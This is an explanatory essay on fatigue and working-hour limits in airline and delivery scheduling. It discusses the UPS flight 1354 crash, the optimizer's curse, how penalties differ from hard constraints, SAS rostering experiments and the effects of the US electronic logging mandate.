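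### UPS flight 1354

At about 04:47 on 14 August 2013, a UPS cargo plane hit the ground just short of the runway at Birmingham, Alabama, and both pilots died. They were 8 hours and 11 minutes into their duty, according to UPS's *Crew Rest*, and had spent less than three of those hours flying. The legal limit on duty was 16 hours, and UPS's own limit for domestic schedules was 13.5.

The FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2014) confirms that stricter limits took effect in January 2014 and applied only to passenger operations, so they would not have covered this flight even if they had been in force. UPS said that the crew's schedule would have complied with them. Claims Journal (2014) reported that at a hearing that February, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, objected that UPS's check had left out earlier multi-day trips.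 By September the NTSB had accepted UPS's conclusion, and its *Crash During a Nighttime Nonprecision Instrument Approach to Landing* (2014) lists among its findings that the schedule would have met the passenger rules.

The Swedish points limit would not have stopped the flight either. Even if every hour counts as night work, the duty up to the planned landing at Birmingham comes to 81 points, below the limit of 90. Counted the same way, the first officer's duty on the previous night comes to 91, or 90 if half an hour of it counts as day.

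Werfelman (2014), in *‘Sooo tired’*, describes what the NTSB learned about the first officer's sleep. She spent much of a 62-hour layover in San Antonio visiting a friend in Houston, and slept at night instead of by day. She had probably been awake for about 13 hours when she reported for work on the evening of 12 August, and for about 22 and a half hours when she landed at Rockford, Illinois, at 05:53. That is as long as Karin has been awake at the end of a night run without a nap. The first officer had had two chances to nap for about an hour beforehand, but investigators couldn't establish whether she slept.

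At Rockford she had 14 and a half hours off. Her phone and tablet use left about five and a half hours for sleep, and she was out of her room for more than four hours in the middle of the day. She texted a friend that she had fallen asleep on every leg the night before. The following night she also had almost two hours in a sleep room at Louisville before the last flight.

The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* gives the probable cause as the crew's decision to continue an unstable approach and their failure to monitor their altitude. The contributing factors include the first officer's fatigue, which the NTSB attributed mostly to her poor use of her time off and partly to the time of day. It considered the captain's fatigue only a possibility. He had told colleagues that his schedules were "killing" him, but he had had at least a week off after each of his last three trips and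 enough time to sleep before this one. The NTSB did not list the schedule as a cause.

For the San Antonio layover this seems fair, since UPS would have paid for a hotel room where she could have adjusted to sleeping by day. It is less convincing for Rockford. Night workers in field studies typically sleep for about five and a half hours, so her daytime sleep opportunity there was not unusual, and the NTSB thought that even full use of the rest periods probably wouldn't have made her fit for that night's duty. Flight Safety Australia's *Final destination* quotes the cockpit recording, in which the pilots remark that 14 hours of rest at Rockford shrinks to about 12 by the time anyone gets to sleep.

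She could also have reported that she was too tired to fly, and UPS would have taken her off duty. But if a review had found her responsible for her fatigue, the company would have deducted the missed hours from her sick leave. Pilots who called in fatigued also got a note in their files, which their union regarded as punishment. The NTSB asked UPS and the union to review whether the system was non-punitive.

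An alertness model working only from the roster would have given the flight a lower score because it landed near the low point of the body clock. It would probably have left out most of the first officer's sleep loss, because it would have credited her with sleep during her long layovers. On SAFTE-FAST's standard settings in the Brazilian study, someone who had not slept in the 13 hours before a night shift would have been credited with a two-hour nap.

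### Why searching for the lowest score makes errors worse

A roster can score well because it is restful or because the model underestimates its risk. A planner who scores a single roster has no particular reason to expect an underestimate, but an optimiser that compares many rosters and keeps the one with the lowest predicted risk will tend to pick one whose risk is underestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even if the estimates are right on average for every option.

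Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Smith and Winkler wrote about choosing the highest value, but the same argument applies to choosing the lowest risk. The roster that the optimiser picks has a predicted risk no higher than that of the truly safest roster, because the optimiser chose the lowest prediction. Its true risk is no lower, because the other roster is the safest. The model therefore understates the picked roster's risk by at least as much as it understates the safest roster's. The understatement averages zero for the safest roster, so it averages zero or more for the picked one.

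The size of the effect depends on how many options there are. If all of them are equally good and the errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the expected error in the winner is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for larger numbers:

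expected error in the winner = (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations

For 1,000 rosters, the model is expected to underestimate the risk of the best-looking one by 3.24 standard deviations. If every roster has a true risk of 100 and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 10, that roster will have a predicted risk of about 68. Searching a million rosters would increase the error only to about 4.9 standard deviations, so most of the error arises early in the search.

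The choice of roster does no harm in this example, since all of them are equally risky. As the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses, the decision need not be bad, but the estimate of how well it will turn out is too optimistic. The harm comes when somebody relies on that estimate. Suppose an airline accepts only rosters with a predicted risk of 75 or less. None of the 1,000 is that safe, but about six will pass by luck, and the optimiser will find them. An airline that puts a price on predicted fatigue has a similar problem, because the search will favour rosters whose fatigue the model underestimates.

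Real rosters differ in risk, which reduces the effect. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected error is 0.54 instead of 0.85. (Smith and Winkler originally gave 0.22, but wrote in a 2007 correction that the effect shrinks more slowly than they had first reported.) Errors are also correlated, because rosters that share most of their flights will share most of the model's mistakes. If the errors of all 1,000 rosters have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, the understatement due to selection falls from 3.24 standard deviations to about one.

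The assumption that the model is right on average for every roster is more worrying. When the model assumes a nap that nobody takes, it lowers the predicted risk of rosters with night shifts but not of day rosters. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out that if biases differ between options, the winner is partly selected for its bias. An optimiser using SAFTE-FAST's standard settings could therefore favour night work preceded by long gaps, where the program assumes the longest naps.

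Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat a surprisingly good score with suspicion and move it towards what is normal for such rosters, a correction that statisticians call shrinkage. If true risks and errors are both normally distributed, the formula is:

adjusted risk = average risk + w × (predicted risk − average risk)

w = T² / (T² + E²)

T is the standard deviation of true risk across rosters, and E is the standard deviation of the model's errors. If all rosters are equally risky, T is zero and every adjusted score equals the average. Shrinkage can also change which roster has the lowest score. Suppose the average risk is 100 and T is 10. A day roster with a predicted risk of 90 and an error of 5 is adjusted to 92. A night roster with a lower predicted risk of 85 but an error of 20 is adjusted to 97, so the day roster now has the lower score.

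This works only if the planner knows T and E. In 10,000 simulated experiments, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) found that shrinkage removed the selection bias on average when its assumptions about the true values were correct. Ben-Haim asks where such probabilities would come from. For rosters, they would have to come from validation studies that compare predictions with the sleep and performance of real crews, separately for day and night work. Better validation can also help reduce the errors themselves. In the case of 1,000 equally risky rosters, halving E halves the understatement.

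An airline can also check the chosen roster by recording how much crews sleep and how well they perform while working it. The search didn't use these measurements, so it can't have selected them for being favourable. The airline would also detect a missing nap this way, an error that shrinkage based on the model's scores alone wouldn't correct.

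## Hard constraints and penalties compared

The delivery firm's ten-hour cap is a poor proxy for fatigue, but if the firm keeps it, it still has to decide whether the software may exceed ten hours by accepting a penalty. With three fixed routes, one well-chosen penalty was enough because a second van always cost €100. In most businesses, an extra hour of work is worth far more on some days than on others, so a penalty large enough to enforce the limit on an ordinary day can be too small on a busy one.

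### One shift, written both ways

Suppose that Karin works h hours, that each hour is worth r euros to the firm, and that the depot is open for 15 hours a day. With a hard constraint, the problem is:

maximise r × h, subject to h ≤ 10

With a soft constraint, it becomes:

maximise r × h − penalty for hours above 10

The firm could charge a linear penalty of €50 for each hour over ten, or a squared penalty of 15 × (h − 10)² euros, which comes to €15 for one hour over, €60 for two and €240 for four.

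Under the hard limit, the best shift is ten hours whatever r is. With the linear penalty, everything depends on whether r is above or below 50. If an hour is worth less than €50, the shift stops at ten hours, and if it is worth more, the shift runs until the depot closes. The squared penalty gets steeper as the shift gets longer. At h hours it is rising by 30 × (h − 10) euros per hour, so the optimiser extends the shift until that rate equals r:

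r = 30 × (h − 10), so h = 10 + r/30

The best shift is 11 hours on a quiet day, when an hour is worth €30, and 14 hours in the weeks before Christmas, when an hour is worth €120.

| Value of an hour | Hard limit | €50 per extra hour | Squared penalty | Both penalties added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €30 | 10 h | 10 h | 11 h | 10 h |
| €60 | 10 h | 15 h | 12 h | 10 h 20 min |
| €120 | 10 h | 15 h | 14 h | 12 h 20 min |

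### The shadow price of a limit

Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, define the Lagrangian as a weighted sum of the objective and the constraints. For Karin's shift it is:

L(h, λ) = r × h − λ × (h − 10)

(They minimise rather than maximise, so their signs differ.) The weight λ, called a multiplier, is subtracted from L for each hour above ten and added for each hour below. If λ is less than r, L is highest with the longest possible shift, and if λ is more than r, L is highest with no shift. If λ equals r, every shift length gives an L of 10 × r, which is the most the firm can earn under the hard limit.

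That value of λ is the shadow price, the amount the firm would gain if the limit were one hour looser. Here it is r, because an eleventh hour would bring in r euros. If Karin had only eight hours of deliveries to make, the limit would not affect the plan and its shadow price would be zero. In convex problems, the firm gains at most twice the shadow price by loosening the limit by two hours, and loses at least that much by tightening it by two hours.

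A hard limit also has a price, although nobody sets it explicitly. The ten-hour limit costs the firm €30 for each hour it rules out on a quiet day and €120 before Christmas. This price changes with demand while Karin's hours stay the same, whereas a fixed penalty would let her hours change instead.

### When a penalty reproduces the limit

A linear penalty can give exactly the same plan as a hard limit. In *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation*, Zhou and Lange (2011) state the conditions under which the penalised and constrained versions of a minimisation problem have the same solutions. The weight on each unit of violation must be larger than every constraint's Lagrange multiplier. The objective and every function with an upper limit must be convex (curving upwards or straight), and any equality constraints must be linear. Some feasible plan must also stay strictly below every upper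 limit (Slater's condition).

Karin's shift meets these conditions because everything in it is linear and a nine-hour shift is strictly under the limit. The €50 penalty is therefore exact when the shadow price is €30, but not when it is €120. If the shadow price is exactly €50, every shift from ten to 15 hours scores the same, so the penalty weight must be strictly larger than the shadow price.

A squared penalty is never exact here. With a weight of w instead of 15, the shift runs over by r/(2w) hours. At the Christmas value of €120, a weight of 15 gives four hours over and a weight of 600 gives six minutes, but no finite weight gives zero. Zhou and Lange note that squared penalties recover the constrained solution only as the weight tends to infinity. This is because the squared penalty has zero slope at the ten-hour limit, so a little overtime is always profitable. At a weight of 15, six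 minutes over costs €0.15 and brings in €3 even on a quiet day. *A unifying theory of exactness of linear penalty functions II* (2018) makes the general point that an exact penalty normally needs a kink at the solution, as the linear one has at ten hours.

The theorem's conditions matter in practice because rosters consist of whole flights and whole routes. In the two-driver firm, loosening the cap from ten hours to 11 saves nothing, because the cheapest plan still needs two vans. The shadow price is therefore zero, but a penalty of €1 an hour is too low to enforce the cap. The optimiser goes back to the 15-hour day, which costs €405 including the penalty, instead of €500. The theorem doesn't apply because routes can't be split, which makes the problem non-convex, and the whole saving comes when the cap reaches 15 hours. The penalty has to exceed €20 an hour, and a planner can find that figure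 only by looking at plans far from the limit.

### Why a fixed weight fails at the peak

If the firm chose its €50 penalty in a quiet month, even thorough testing would always show Karin finishing at ten hours, just as under a hard limit. Once demand rises enough to make an hour worth more than €50, the best shift jumps to 15 hours. A fixed penalty protects people only up to a certain level of demand, and tests below that level can't show where it is.

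The squared penalty, by contrast, lets shifts run slightly over ten hours every day, but the excess grows gradually, so a planner would see 11-hour shifts long before 14-hour ones. Adding the two penalties together keeps the kink at ten hours and slows the growth beyond it, as the last column of the table shows. A planner could instead raise the linear penalty to €130, above the highest value an hour is ever likely to have. In this example, it would then act as a hard limit except when no plan could respect the limit.

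Engineers who train neural networks have a similar problem. They often handle a requirement by adding it to the objective with a fixed weight. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that this is often the wrong default when the requirement is non-negotiable. In Karin's case, this method would charge the firm €50 for every hour she works, starting with the first. She wouldn't work at all on a quiet day, and she would work 15 hours a day before Christmas. Ramirez and colleagues prove that in some non-convex problems no weight produces the right solution, because small weights leave the requirement unmet and large ones give solutions that go far beyond it.

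They also tried this on a classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tested 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. Adjusting the weight during training, so that it rose while the model was short of the target, worked for 15 of 20 settings. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight, but each attempt requires another training run.

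Two of Ramirez and colleagues' objections seem to hold even for the penalties they exempt, which are those that apply only to the excess, such as Karin's €50. One is that a weight sets a trade-off, so the resulting hours depend on everything else in the problem. The other is about accountability. Anybody who reads the settings can see if a manager changes the limit from ten hours to 14, but if the manager instead cuts the penalty from €50 to €25, the settings still show ten hours and the change looks like ordinary tuning.

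A penalty may suit a quantity that has no clear threshold, and fatigue mostly has none. That is a good reason to penalise the ninth and tenth hours of work, but a weaker reason to leave the fifteenth without a hard limit, because the penalty protects the operator there only if somebody has correctly guessed the peak value of the work.

Software can also search for the weights. *Dynamic Weight Setting for Personnel Scheduling with Many Objectives*, by Kletzander and Musliu, describes such a system, which they built for a company's scheduling software and tested on Austrian bus drivers' schedules. They consider weights very difficult to set by hand, partly because the same change can have different effects in different problems. Users instead state the result they want, such as cutting one objective by 10% while letting another get worse by no more than 5%, and the system adjusts the weights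 until a schedule achieves it.

The system also turns each hard rule into a penalty. If a schedule breaks a rule, the system multiplies that rule's weight by between two and 100 and runs the solver again. Karin's €50 penalty would become €100, which still gives a 15-hour shift at Christmas, and then €200, which brings the shift back to ten hours. As a safety margin, the system then doubles the weights it had to change and does a final, longer run. A hard limit may therefore be a penalty inside a solver, but the system still counts a run as successful only if the schedule breaks no hard rule. It keeps raising the weight until a run succeeds or it stops trying.

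### Adding up penalties across people

Scheduling software usually adds everyone's penalties into one total. If the penalty is linear, ten excess hours add the same amount to it whether one driver works all of them or ten drivers work one each.

*Second International Nurse Rostering Competition (INRC-II)* (Ceschia, Dang and colleagues, 2015) lists all the penalties used in a contest between scheduling programs. Some rules were hard, including minimum staffing and a ban on certain shift sequences, such as an early shift the day after a late one. Programs lost points for breaking the other rules, including 30 for each nurse missing from the ideal staffing level, 30 for each day a nurse worked beyond the maximum number in a row, and 20 for each shift above the nurse's contract.

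One nurse who worked six days too many in a row therefore added 180 penalty points, the same as six nurses who each worked one day too many. Keeping a nurse on for one extra day to fill a gap in the ideal staffing removed 30 points and added 30, so the total stayed the same unless the nurse was also over contract. These penalties come from the rules of a contest, and hospitals may use quite different ones.

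Suppose the delivery firm has ten drivers and applies its two penalties to weekly hours above 50. The table compares four possible weeks.

| Excess hours in the week | Total excess | Cost at €50 an hour | Cost with squared penalty | Largest excess for one driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One driver has 10 | 10 | €500 | €1,500 | 10 |
| Ten drivers have 1 each | 10 | €500 | €150 | 1 |
| One driver has 4 | 4 | €200 | €240 | 4 |
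| Ten drivers have 3 each | 30 | €1,500 | €1,350 | 3 |

The squared penalty is convex, meaning that each excess hour adds more to the penalty than the one before, so it strongly favours spreading the work. Spreading the work reduces total harm only if the risk also rises faster as the excess grows. Folkard and Tucker's accident figures rise steeply late in a shift, which supports a convex penalty. In Van Dongen's experiment, lapses of attention rose almost in proportion to excess hours awake. If that held for drivers, spreading the hours would distribute the risk more fairly without reducing the total.

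Another approach is to minimise the worst case, which is the most excess hours any one driver works. The optimiser would then choose the last week in the table over the third, because three hours is less than four, even though the drivers would work 30 excess hours in total instead of four. If one driver unavoidably works six excess hours, the other nine can also work up to six each without making the score worse.

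Of these methods, only a cap on each person's excess guarantees anything to an individual. With a cap of two hours, the firm could use only the second week in the table. But a cap does not favour schedules that keep people well below it, so planners often combine it with a convex penalty. *A Constraint-directed Local Search Approach to Nurse Rostering Problems* (2009) describes a benchmark problem in which part-time nurses are supposed to work two or three shifts in a row. Four in a row incurs a penalty of 1 point, five incurs 4 and six incurs 9, and a hard rule forbids a seventh day.

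Musikka used the same combination at SAS for the points that measured how heavy each person's month was. The cap was 1,900 points, and above 1,200 points each person added this to the cost:

(points − 1,200)² / 100

Someone at the cap added 4,900, as much as 49 people with 1,300 points each added together. The hardest-worked people in the new schedules had 15% less work than those in the original schedule. Musikka measured this in the same points the optimiser was trying to spread out, so the result shows only that the method spreads points well.

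### Ninety-nine people and one

Musikka also gave an example of how a squared cost could go wrong. In schedule A, 100 people all work at 100% of a normal load. In schedule B, 99 of them work at 80% and "one poor soul" works at 200%. If the cost is the sum of everyone's squared workload, A costs 100 and B costs only 67.4:

A: 100 × 1² = 100
B: 99 × 0.8² + 2² = 67.4

The optimiser would therefore choose B, although it is hardly fairer. Most of B's advantage comes from containing less work. Schedule A contains 100 full workloads, while B contains 99 × 0.8 + 2 = 81.2, almost a fifth less. If everyone shared B's work equally, each person would work at 81.2% and the cost would be 65.9, which is lower than B's. If A's work were divided so that one colleague had a double workload, the other 99 would work at just under 99% and the cost would be 101, which is higher than A's. For a fixed amount of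 work, a squared cost is always lowest when the shares are equal.

At SAS the amount was not quite fixed, because the points also covered things like disrupted sleep times, which a clever arrangement could reduce. So the worry still applies in a more realistic form. With one person at 200%, the total cost falls to 100, the same as in A, if the other 99 work at 98.5%. The whole group then has about 99.5 workloads. Doubling one person's load would therefore lower the squared cost if it saved slightly more than half of one normal workload overall. That is a saving of about 0.5% in a group of 100 and about 0.05% in a group of 1,000.

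Musikka's cap rules out this outcome for anyone who would go over 1,900 points. Choosing the cap took trial and error, since it had to be above the average but as low as possible while still leaving enough crew for the flights. Lowering it this far minimises the worst case, and Musikka suggested searching for the limit by repeatedly halving the range of possible caps. Each trial took a full optimisation run, but the best cap typically varied by only a few percent between schedules, so planners would not have to repeat the whole search every month.

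### Ranking goals instead of weighing them

Some software avoids weights between the most important goals by ranking them. It compares two plans on the first goal and looks at the second only if they tie. Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026), in *ASTOR*, write the two methods side by side. In simplified form, with V₁ and V₂ for the total violations at the first and second levels:

weighted: minimise cost + w₁ × V₁ + w₂ × V₂
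ranked: minimise V₁, then V₂, then cost

In the ranked version, no improvement at a lower level can make up for a loss at a higher one.

Timefold's scheduling software gives each plan a score with three levels: hard, medium and soft. In an example from Timefold's *Constraints*, a plan that breaks no hard constraint but has a soft score of −1,000,000 beats a plan that breaks one but has a perfect soft score. A large enough cost saving could outweigh Karin's €50 penalty, but no saving can outweigh a broken hard constraint.

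Strict ranking protects a limit only against constraints at lower levels. Timefold's *Configuring employee well-being* explains that the company models most well-being constraints as soft, and that the solver may break them to keep a plan feasible or to satisfy higher-priority constraints. The concerns it lists include too little rest between shifts, too many demanding shifts in a row, and overwork. Filling as many shifts as possible is a medium constraint, which ranks above soft ones. If a customer has entered rest only as a soft constraint, filling one more shift therefore outweighs any amount of lost rest.

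Timefold presents well-being constraints as an addition to labour law, and customers can also set hard constraints for rules that employees must follow. Its *Planning AI concepts* gives the example of an invalid hospital roster that fills every shift but leaves staff no time to sleep. The solver can reject such a roster only if someone has entered a hard constraint on rest.

Within the soft level, Timefold uses weights, and the default weight is 1. If an employee should work at most 240 minutes a day and the plan assigns 300, the penalty is 60 points, or 120 if the customer doubles the weight. The penalty is linear, so it has the same weaknesses as Karin's €50. A customer who keeps the default is still weighting overwork against every other soft goal, perhaps without realising it.

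The drawback of ranking is that it ignores how large a violation is compared with the benefit. If a ten-hour limit is at the top level, the software will not produce a schedule that exceeds it by six minutes, even to save the firm €10,000. Planners who want some flexibility may therefore put a strict outer limit at the hard level and a gentler limit at a lower level.

It is also easy to replace a ranking with a weighted sum by mistake. Goel and colleagues tested systems in which a language model turns a written request into an optimisation problem for a solver. Their own system, ASTOR, made six errors on 75 problems with ranked preferences. In five of those errors, it had added the preferences and the cost together, so the solver violated preferences to reduce the cost. A weighted sum can reproduce a ranking only if the weight on the higher goal is larger than the most the solver could gain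 on lower goals for each unit by which it violates the higher one.

The same experiments suggest that a language model should not write the roster itself. When Goel and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash directly for nurse rosters, it broke a hard constraint or failed to produce a roster in 13 of 15 cases. When the same model wrote a program for a solver instead, nine of the 15 rosters were optimal, and the other six were within two penalty points of the best possible score.

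### Three ways to soften a rule

Musikka described three ways to turn a hard rule into a soft one. A planner can keep the limit and penalise plans that come close to it, penalise small breaches and forbid larger ones, or penalise all breaches without forbidding any. Musikka considered these mathematically the same because each needs only a point where the penalty begins and a point where plans become forbidden. To allow any breach, the planner sets the second point so far away that no plan reaches it.

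The table applies each version to Karin's ten-hour rule, using the squared penalty.

| Version | Cost begins at | Plans illegal above | Quiet day (€30) | Before Christmas (€120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for coming close | 9 h | 10 h | 10 h | 10 h |
| Small breaches allowed | 10 h | 11 h | 11 h | 11 h |
| Any breach allowed | 10 h | no limit | 11 h | 14 h |

One piece of code can produce all three rows, so Musikka is right about the mathematics. But the rows are very different for Karin, because only the first keeps the limit that the rule originally set. On days when an hour is worth less than €30, the first version also ends her shift before ten hours, which leaves a margin for delays.

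Musikka tested the first version on SAS's minimum rest rule, which required 12 hours between flying duties at the home base and 10 elsewhere. The planned schedule always had to respect the rule, but a late flight could cut into the rest. SAS then had to pay the crew member 11.84% of a month's salary, or about 3,000 Swedish kronor, under the union agreement. Musikka estimated the chance of such a delay from earlier months' flights, multiplied it by the payment, and added the result to the cost of each schedule. In a comparison using one month of real traffic data, the number of times crew would have had too little rest fell from ten to five.

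Those are small numbers, and Musikka described the saving of 15,000 kronor a month as "really not a big deal". But the experiment shows that a penalty can usefully add a margin to a hard limit. The size of the margin depended on what a breach cost SAS, so a smaller payment to the crew would have weakened the optimiser's incentive to leave one.

Basing a penalty on the company's real costs is riskier without a hard limit. Musikka imagined a courier firm that works out that its drivers should park illegally and pay the fines because finding a legal space takes too long. Similarly, an optimiser that could break the minimum rest rule any number of times, at 3,000 kronor each, would cut sleep whenever a flight was worth more than that.

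Soft rules are also hard for employees to check. If an agreement forbids shifts that start before 06:00, a union can see from the roster whether the airline has kept to it. Musikka contrasts this with a rule that allows earlier starts if the company saves at least ten kronor for each minute. To check that, the union would have to know what every alternative schedule would have cost.

As a compromise, Musikka suggested an allowance of, say, 120 minutes of work before 06:00 each month. A union could easily check the total, but a penalty can't reliably produce it. A planner might find a penalty per early start that gives exactly 120 minutes in September, but the same penalty could give a different total in October, when the timetable has changed. With several such allowances, the penalties would also affect one another. Carmen's software could enforce the total directly as a constraint on the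 whole roster, but the company advised against such constraints because they slowed the optimiser.

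## What happens when schedules reach a hard limit

When demand rises, an optimiser may accept a fixed penalty for exceeding a limit, but it can't schedule anyone past a hard one. Its objective doesn't reward leaving a margin, though, so the cheapest roster often uses nearly all the permitted hours, and one late flight can push someone over the limit. Managers who still need more work done have to get it from something the rules don't cover, or ask the regulator to loosen the limit.

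### Why the best plan is at a corner

Suppose Karin drives an electric van and divides her day between city and country deliveries. An hour in the city brings in €30 and uses 6 kWh of the battery, and an hour in the country brings in €40 and uses 12 kWh. The battery holds 84 kWh, and Karin can drive for at most ten hours. With c hours in the city and k hours in the country, neither of them negative, the problem is:

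maximise 30c + 40k, subject to c + k ≤ 10 and 6c + 12k ≤ 84

On a graph, the plans that meet these conditions fill a four-sided area. Its corners are:

| City | Country | Total driving | Battery used | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 h | 0 h | 0 h | 0 kWh | €0 |
| 10 h | 0 h | 10 h | 60 kWh | €300 |
| 0 h | 7 h | 7 h | 84 kWh | €280 |
| 6 h | 4 h | 10 h | 84 kWh | €340 |

The last row is the best corner and also the best plan overall. A plan that leaves both time and charge unused could earn more with a few more minutes of work, so the best plan must be on the edge of the area. Revenue changes at a constant rate along a straight edge, so one of the corners at its ends earns at least as much as any point between them.

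The same holds for linear problems with any number of variables, as long as the feasible region is bounded. In a problem with 1,000 variables, a corner is a plan that is exactly at the limit of at least 1,000 constraints, although many of these only prevent a quantity from being negative.

The limit that protects the driver doesn't always bind. If the battery held only 54 kWh, the best plan would be nine hours in the city, and the ten-hour limit would have a shadow price of zero. If the firm then bought a bigger battery, Karin would be back at ten hours, although nobody had changed the rule on driving time.

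Rosters consist of whole flights, so the best roster may stop a little short of a limit because another flight won't fit. But it can be hard to keep rosters away from a limit deliberately. Musikka wanted SAS's schedules to stay well below the cap of 270 duty points a week. The new workload scoring reduced the load on the hardest-worked people, but the schedules still came exactly as close to the 90-point and 270-point limits as before.

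### How organisations drift to the edge

Companies can reach the limit of safe operation without any software. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described how in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation as a point moving inside three boundaries: bankruptcy, a workload greater than staff will accept, and loss of control over safety. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do the job to avoid overwork. Both pressures tend to move the organisation towards the safety boundary through many small changes in how people work, unless something such as a safety campaign counteracts them.

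An optimiser can reach the limit in a single run, and it stops exactly there because someone has entered it as a constraint. The organisations Rasmussen described usually can't see the safety boundary, because when they remove one safeguard, the others often still work and nothing happens to warn them. A legal limit on hours doesn't mark that boundary, since fatigue builds up gradually and some people tire much sooner than others. A roster at the legal limit may therefore already be unsafe for some of the crew.

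The software also lacks the resistance to overwork that staff provide in Rasmussen's model, unless a planner has entered it as a constraint or a penalty.

Rasmussen's account gives no way to measure how far an organisation is from the boundary, and it could explain almost any accident after the event. But SAS provides a small example of a margin gradually shrinking. Its rosters contained "blank days", on which a crew member was available but had no flight. According to Musikka, these days were meant to show the union, the crew and management that there were people to spare. Over the years, planners came to rely on them partly as extra standby cover, so the planners needed less ordinary standby cover.

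Musikka also thought that planners could often get a better schedule by accepting fewer blank days. An optimiser that did this would not have broken any rules, but it would have used up a reserve that the airline had started to depend on. Musikka knew the danger and checked the number of blank days in every new schedule.

### How much margin a plan needs

Suppose Karin must have 11 hours of rest between shifts. If she is due to finish at 20:00 and start again at 07:00, the plan is legal, but any delay in the evening cuts into her rest. Suppose also that her delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 minutes, so that short delays are common and long ones are rare. The chance of a delay longer than m minutes is then:

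e^(−m/20)

| Margin above 11 hours | Next start | Chance of too little rest |
|---|---|---|
| none | 07:00 | 100% |
| 20 minutes | 07:20 | 37% |
| 40 minutes | 07:40 | 14% |
| 60 minutes | 08:00 | 5% |
| 92 minutes | 08:32 | 1% |

A planner who allows for the average delay of 20 minutes will still leave Karin short of rest more than a third of the time. To avoid this, the planner can use a *chance constraint*, which limits the probability of breaking a rule. For a 5% chance:

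e^(−m/20) ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ 20 × ln 20, or about 60 minutes

The optimiser can treat this as an ordinary hard constraint of 12 hours of planned rest, and will then tend to plan exactly 12. That is fine as long as everybody remembers what the extra hour is for. A manager looking for savings will see an hour above the legal minimum in every roster, and on most days that hour will seem unnecessary.

A 5% risk per night also adds up. If Karin has 12 such rests in a month and the delays are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one will be too short. Reducing that to 5% for the whole month would take a margin of about 109 minutes each time.

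Delays often aren't independent, because one snowstorm can hold up everyone at once. If 100 drivers each have a 5% chance of a short rest, five will be short of rest on an average night. If the delays are independent, more than ten will be short of rest on only about 1% of nights. If a storm delays them all, most of the 100 may be short of rest, and giving each driver an hour's margin will help less than having spare drivers. Musikka notes that some airlines have taken several days to return to their planned schedules after violent snowstorms.

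Musikka's minimum-rest experiment at SAS penalised the risk of a late flight cutting into rest. This in effect set the margin separately for each flight, with little for flights that were usually on time and more for those that were often late.

Past delays only moderately predicted future ones, with a correlation of 0.42 between a flight's average lateness in August 2005 and in September. Besides receiving compensation, crew who lost rest could ask SAS to reschedule them, and the cost of rescheduling was harder to estimate. Musikka assumed it would be about one day's standby pay, which was close to the compensation payment, and so treated the two outcomes as costing the same.

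Short rests fell from ten to five under the new schedule, while every flight still had a crew and most of the other measures showed no visible difference. The drop could have been luck, because if each of the 15 short rests had been equally likely to fall under either schedule, the new one would have had five or fewer about 15% of the time.

The mechanism is plausible, however, because the new penalty made the optimiser less likely to schedule early starts after flights that often ran late. Musikka concluded that short rests had not been much of a problem at SAS even before the change, so there was little room for improvement.

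### Pressure moves to whatever has no limit

If Karin already drives for ten hours, the firm can earn more from her day only by changing something else, such as the number of parcels she delivers per hour. The same thing happened to crew preferences at SAS, where cabin crew could bid for particular flights or days off and the bids had a small weight in the cost function. Musikka found that when crewing every flight was difficult, the optimiser overrode the bids first. SAS intended this, since it meant to honour preferences only when the choice made no difference to the airline.

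In American trucking, pressure on drivers to exceed their legal hours seems to have become pressure to speed. Drivers could work for up to 14 hours a day and drive for 11 of them (Congressional Research Service, *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers*, 2020). Many kept paper logs, which were easy to falsify. From 18 December 2017, nearly all trucks had to carry an electronic device that recorded driving time. The Department of Transportation had predicted that this would prevent 1,844 crashes and save 26 lives a year.

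Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, looked at what happened next. The University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* explains that they used four million roadside inspections, along with every crash that met the federal reporting threshold between January 2017 and September 2018. Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The researchers used eight of these carriers as a control group and compared them with smaller firms:

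effect of the mandate = change at small carriers − change at large carriers

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as a national rise in traffic. It works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the mandate.

At carriers with a single truck, violations of the hours rules fell by 43%, but violations for unsafe driving, which include speeding and following too closely, rose by 26%. Crashes at small firms didn't fall relative to those at large firms, and may have risen.

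This is probably because most of these drivers earn money by the amount they haul, not by the hour. A driver who used to cover 660 miles in 12 hours at 55 mph has to average 60 mph to cover the same distance in the legal 11. No software instructed drivers to speed. Many of them owned their trucks and made the choice themselves, although they did not control how customers paid for freight or how long they waited at loading docks.

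The evidence on violations is stronger than the evidence on crashes. News reports often said that crashes among owner-operators rose 11.6%, but that figure is a raw comparison of weekly averages in 2017 and 2018. It comes from an earlier article by the same researchers, MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, and the published paper is more cautious. The data also end only five months after strict enforcement began in April 2018. Inspections may partly explain even the rise in unsafe-driving violations, if officers who no longer had to study paper logs had more time to notice other offences.

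Before the mandate, however, *An observational study of the safety benefits of electronic logging devices*, by Hickman, Guo and colleagues, used carriers' own records and reported fewer crashes among trucks that had the devices. Both results could be right. A company that chooses to install the devices may also plan routes that drivers can finish within the legal hours, whereas the mandate applied to small operators whose income had depended on exceeding those hours.

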